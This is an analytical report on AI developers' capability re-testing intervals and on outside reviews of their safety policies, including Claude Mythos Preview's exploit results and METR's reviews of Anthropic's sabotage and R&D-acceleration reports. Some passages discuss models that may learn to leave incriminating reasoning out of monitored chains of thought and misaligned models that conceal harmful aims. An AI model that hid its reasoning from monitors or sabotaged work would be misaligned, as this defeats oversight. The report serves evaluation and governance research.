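There is some evidence that Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 safeguards in advance. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans for them, including access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and a rapid response to jailbreaks. The safeguards it applied to Claude Opus 4 seven months later had much the same structure.

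However, the timing makes it hard to credit the testing interval. Anthropic published those plans on the same day that it lengthened the interval from three months to six. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had stronger safeguards ready in the summer of 2025, after dropping their numerical intervals. All three companies still had capability thresholds with safeguards attached, and regular launches that required them to compare their models with those thresholds. The argument therefore supports the thresholds more than the intervals.

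The argument about baselines is more convincing, but only if the old and new scores are comparable. Anthropic replaced its autonomy tasks in 2024, and Deloitte changed its grading of the uplift trials in 2025. Both changes may have improved the tests, but they also made it harder to compare models over time. A developer can avoid this by running both the old and new tests on at least one model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

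In a 2026 case, a developer discovered a major unexpected ability without a re-testing clause. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected partners, who would use it to find and fix security flaws.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model. Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits (working methods of attack) without human help. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

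In another regular test, Anthropic's models try to crash about a thousand open-source software projects, and staff grade the worst result on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

Anthropic had expected a strong model, but probably not such a large improvement in hacking. It said early signs during training suggested "very strong general capabilities". For the first time, it reviewed a model's alignment for 24 hours before making an early version widely available to its own staff, on 24 February. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage internal systems.

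Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that its hacking abilities "emerged" from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, the company had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Staff who foresaw better coding could also have foreseen better hacking, but the size of the improvement was harder to predict. Neither document gives an earlier forecast.

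Outside estimates also understated the trend. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute had estimated the doubling time for AI cyber capabilities at eight months in November 2025, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. The advance was clearest in developing exploits. Epoch AI, a research organisation, considered it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws in practice, partly because existing benchmarks for that skill had become too easy.

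Anthropic's own testing quickly revealed the leap. Futurism, citing Bloomberg, quoted Logan Graham, the head of the company's Frontier Red Team: "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different." The standard tests did little to measure the difference. Anthropic ran 35 Cybench challenges, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts, so staff turned to searching for unknown flaws in real software. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) recalled that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn individual flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

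The case clearly meets two of the four conditions for a catch, priority and consequence, and probably meets a third, surprise. It does not meet the fourth, cause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which had no fixed testing interval, took effect the day staff gained access to the model. The policy's rule on significantly more capable models covers only what Anthropic must publish. Anthropic also said that its policy did not require it to restrict the release.

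The older clauses might have prompted earlier tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute during training, perhaps before staff began to use the model widely. But those tests would have revealed the leap only if they had included developing exploits for real software. Anthropic could make the Firefox comparison because it had already run the experiment on Opus 4.6. This supports the argument for keeping baselines, even though no interval clause prompted that earlier experiment.

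Anthropic also introduced a measure of unusual progress that a future surprise clause could use. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into one index and compared how fast its best models improved in a recent period with how fast they improved before. Anthropic found that recent progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where it divided the two periods. It then recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks exceptional when it first appears.

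The range is wide because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and the result depends on which benchmarks the company includes. Like effective compute, a general index could also miss a leap in a single dangerous skill. But before training its next model, a company could choose the benchmarks, the periods and the ratio that would trigger new tests. That would give "exceptional" a definition that outsiders could check.

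## What outside assessments found

No published outside assessment seems to compare the dates of a company's dangerous-capability tests with its re-testing clause. Most assessors graded the wording of safety policies or companies' overall safety practices, relying mainly on public documents. METR had much deeper access to Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, but used it to judge how dangerous the company's models were and how fast they were improving.

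### Comparing the policy texts

METR published its comparison of twelve safety policies in March 2025 and updated it that December. Both times, METR found that nine of the twelve covered when or how often to test, but in December it added Meta to that group and removed xAI.

Both editions counted OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having a rule on testing frequency. OpenAI dropped its 2x interval between the two editions, and Google DeepMind had already replaced its figures with "regularly" by March.

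METR counted any policy that addresses timing, so a vague promise counts as much as a precise one. The comparison's quotations are more useful than its totals for judging how strict a policy is. METR did not set out to check whether the companies kept their promises.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies' practices as well as their policies in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. They worked from evidence on 35 indicators, which they could weight as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

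The evidence was public material up to 8 November 2025 and a survey of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. The answers included information that was not in public documents, but they were the companies' own statements.

Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2024, according to the United Nations University. The table gives the overall grades of the three main companies since then, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The July 2025 figures come from the index's summer edition, and the latest figures come from *AI Safety Index* (2026).

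| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C− (1.76) |
| December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

These grades provide very little information about re-testing. None of the 35 indicators in the December 2025 edition mentions the timing or frequency of tests in its name. The closest indicators are dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, and risk analysis and evaluation. The experts may have considered timing under any of these.

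In February 2026, Anthropic dropped both its 4x and its six-month conditions for a comprehensive assessment. Its overall score fell by only 0.01 between the editions before and after that change, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. The experts may have thought that Anthropic's new Risk Reports made up for the lost intervals, or they may have given the intervals little weight. The editions are also not fully comparable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition had seven reviewers, nine companies and 37 indicators.

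The panel's December 2025 recommendations were more specific than its grades. It asked Anthropic to replace loosely defined criteria with quantitative thresholds tied to risk, OpenAI to define clearly when safeguards apply, and Google DeepMind to set measurable criteria and a procedure for acting when a model passes a threshold. These recommendations concern thresholds rather than testing intervals, but outsiders can check a testing rule only if it also has a measurable condition.

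The panel urged xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4. It also urged Google DeepMind to stop being selective in how it chose and paid its outside evaluators.

SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed twelve companies in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, but SaferAI found risk management weak or very weak at all twelve. SaferAI's four headings were risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. The Future of Life Institute used the same four as its indicators for safety frameworks, so the similarity between the two organisations' rankings may partly reflect a shared method.

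### METR's review of the pilot sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an example of what an assessor can learn with access to a company's internal evidence. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR checked that argument between August and October 2025, in several steps:

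1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, and the internal evidence it had used to rule out its ASL-4 autonomy threshold.
2. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that METR's access to the model was good enough to elicit roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen.
3. METR asked for more detail in five areas, including how Anthropic calculated effective compute.
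4. METR sought private interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.
5. Both sides revised their documents. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9.

The third step exposed a mistake. If developers train a model on what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave out incriminating reasoning, which makes monitoring less reliable. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible, and an assessor who relied on the checklist alone would have accepted that answer. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

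The review is also relevant to whether outsiders can check judgements about effective compute. Anthropic showed METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute for Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic explained little about its method at first, but later described how it had estimated the gains from better algorithms and said whether Opus 4's final SWE-bench score fitted a projection from early in its reinforcement learning.

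METR could not directly verify the estimates. It agreed that Anthropic should keep them out of the public report, although they and the details about Opus 4.1 were the only redactions it thought mattered to its assessment. So Anthropic had a figure for Opus 4 but published none in the system card.

METR agreed that Opus 4.1 was similar enough to Opus 4 for the same risk argument to apply. This makes Anthropic's decision not to run a comprehensive assessment of Opus 4.1 more credible. But METR was judging sabotage risk and did not report whether Opus 4.1 was below the 4x limit.

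METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic had been too confident in some of its arguments, such as the assumption that a model with harmful aims would reveal them in its written reasoning. METR also found it plausible that Opus 4 could reliably do hour-long software tasks with very expensive scaffolding, such as taking a consensus of 1,000 attempts. METR did not consider this dangerous in itself, but the finding suggests that ordinary test scores were well below the most the model could do.

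METR recommended, among other things, that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models will perform, partly to "surface any surprising developments". A clause that requires re-testing after surprising results depends on such predictions.

METR conducted its review under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the text before publication but made no changes. Anthropic told METR that no employee had reported a sabotage-related breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This assurance did not cover the testing schedule, which METR did not audit.

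### More reviews, with varying access

METR reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports in 2026. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Some of these objections seem to apply to the survey of 18 employees that Anthropic used to assess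 Opus 4.5 in 2025.

The assessors had less material for an October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

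METR also depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens.

### Progress at about twice the earlier pace

METR's largest investigation, in the autumn of 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

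METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x if the analysis includes models from other companies. It is based on well-specified tasks with clear answers, so it may not hold for messier work. It also does not show that models are improving twice as fast at, for example, helping people make biological weapons.

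Readers cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that this material had been redacted and to share its main conclusions about risk. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Unreleased models were an important part of the evidence that progress was accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi who criticised the o1 system card, writes that the public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a jump with Claude Mythos Preview. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to about 1.9x. An assessor who saw only released models, or a developer that tested only before releases, could therefore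 have underestimated the change.

### What Anthropic had told the public

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses it in a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI.

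In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, Anthropic reported a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

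METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". That wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but understated how close the company might be to its threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concludes from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration by November. Cotra also notes that Anthropic had written in a securities filing a few days earlier that it "may imminently meet" this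 threshold.

The acceleration surprised some experts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Anthropic was probably less surprised, since it had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in a system card about six weeks earlier.

### What faster progress does to a calendar interval

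When models improve faster, a calendar interval allows more progress between tests. If progress becomes *s* times as fast, *T* months cover as much progress as *sT* months did before. A company would have to shorten the interval to *T/s* months to keep progress between tests the same.

The table applies this to a six-month interval, using METR's range of estimates.

| Pace compared with before | Earlier progress that six months now covers | Interval needed to match six months before |
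|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 6.6 months | 5.5 months |
| 1.4x | 8.4 months | 4.3 months |
| 2x | 12 months | 3 months |
| 2.9x | 17.4 months | 2.1 months |

By METR's central estimate, AI models now improve about as much in six months as they previously did in a year. To get the protection that testing every six months used to provide, a company would have to test every three months, the interval Anthropic gave up in October 2024.

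The effect is larger when expressed as effective compute, because the growth compounds. In six months, effective compute would grow about 6-fold at the pace Anthropic earlier estimated, but 35-fold at twice that pace. This is only an illustration, since METR's main published measure was an index of benchmark results, and its baseline was Anthropic's own progress rather than the average for the field.

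The finding does not mean that Anthropic's six-month interval was too long when the company chose it. METR's faster period began around October 2025, and the six-month condition ended the following February. But the pace took only about a year to start changing enough to make the interval outdated. The schedule of Anthropic's Risk Reports now has the same problem.

A re-testing interval based on effective compute adjusts automatically when progress speeds up, provided the measure captures the gains. But if the pace doubles, as much progress occurs during a month-long round of tests as used to occur in two months.

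Progress may speed up further. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Cotra estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must already be working to double the overall pace:

- If training compute grows no faster than before, the gains from better methods must grow perhaps 2–3 times as fast to double overall progress.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If output depends on the square root of each, a 2–3x increase from labour alone requires 2² to 3² times as much labour, or 4–9x.
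- New ideas also get harder to find, so the necessary increase rises over time, perhaps to about 10x by now.

Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12x, close to Cotra's figure. Both numbers are rough, and Cotra's depends on a very simple model of research. If better AI models speed up research even more, a company would have to keep shortening the calendar interval between tests.

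### The case for flexible clauses

Developers argue that fixed rules become outdated and create bad incentives. In October 2024, Anthropic blamed its three-month interval for rushed testing, and in 2025 OpenAI pointed out that models could improve without major training runs. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examine the arguments behind Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

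Anthropic mainly argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose influence over safety. It also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold could force the company to add very costly safeguards or pause. Anthropic also considered it "overly rigid" to specify safeguards for capability levels that were still far off.

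If a 4x increase requires weeks of expensive re-testing, a company has a reason to estimate the increase at 3.9x. A looser rule reduces that incentive, but it also makes testing easier to avoid.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first, mostly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They became more positive after studying it closely. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and an earlier footnote had already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They thought a company should be honest about its constraints rather than leave commitments in its policy that it will not follow. They also thought the Risk Reports made Anthropic more transparent.

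Williams and Freund's main reservation was that the new reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to seek an independent review of a report only if it covered a "highly capable" model and the company considered the report significantly redacted. A model counted as "highly capable" only if it could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in strategically important fields. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding similar reports.

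They discuss six main changes to the policy, and the loss of the fixed testing intervals is not one of them. They do mention a commitment to an annual third-party review of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments. If that review included the dates of tests and the growth between them, it could establish whether the company had tested on time.

METR's findings partly support both sides of this debate. The change of pace strengthens the case against a fixed re-testing interval. But a flexible clause relies on the company to judge when its models have changed enough to need testing, and Anthropic's August report shows that the company's public account of that judgement can leave out important doubts. An interval based on measured growth, with an outside reviewer who can see the calculation, would meet both objections better than "regularly" or "every six months".

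### Where the assessors agree and disagree

The assessments differ most in what their authors could see.

| Assessment | What the assessors examined | Material beyond public documents | Evidence about re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's policy comparisons, 2025 | Policy texts | None | Nine of twelve policies cover timing |
| SaferAI, 2025 | Risk management at twelve companies | Unclear | None reported |
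| Future of Life Institute, 2024–2026 | Policies and practices | Information supplied by companies | No separate indicator |
| Williams and Freund, 2026 | Anthropic's rewritten policy | None cited | New reports rely on the company's own account |
| METR's pilot review, 2025 | Anthropic's case that sabotage risk was low | Internal evidence and one staff interview | An estimate of effective compute that METR could not verify |
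| METR's acceleration assessment, 2026 | Pace of progress at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Progress about twice as fast as before |

The Future of Life Institute's panel and SaferAI both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but considered even these two well short of good practice. The panel, METR, and Williams and Freund all saw problems with relying on a company's own account. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low in 2025 and in July 2026, so its criticisms were mainly about evidence and reasoning.

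Outside assessments disagree about how precise companies' commitments should be. The Future of Life Institute's panel wanted measurable thresholds and clear triggers. Williams and Freund were more willing to accept looser commitments if a company explained its decisions openly, although they thought Anthropic could have made more firm promises, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

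Opinions also differ on how much secrecy is reasonable. METR considered the redactions in the 2025 sabotage report a fair balance between commercial interests and transparency. The redactions in the 2026 assessment removed far more of the evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and thought Congress should ask to see the full version.
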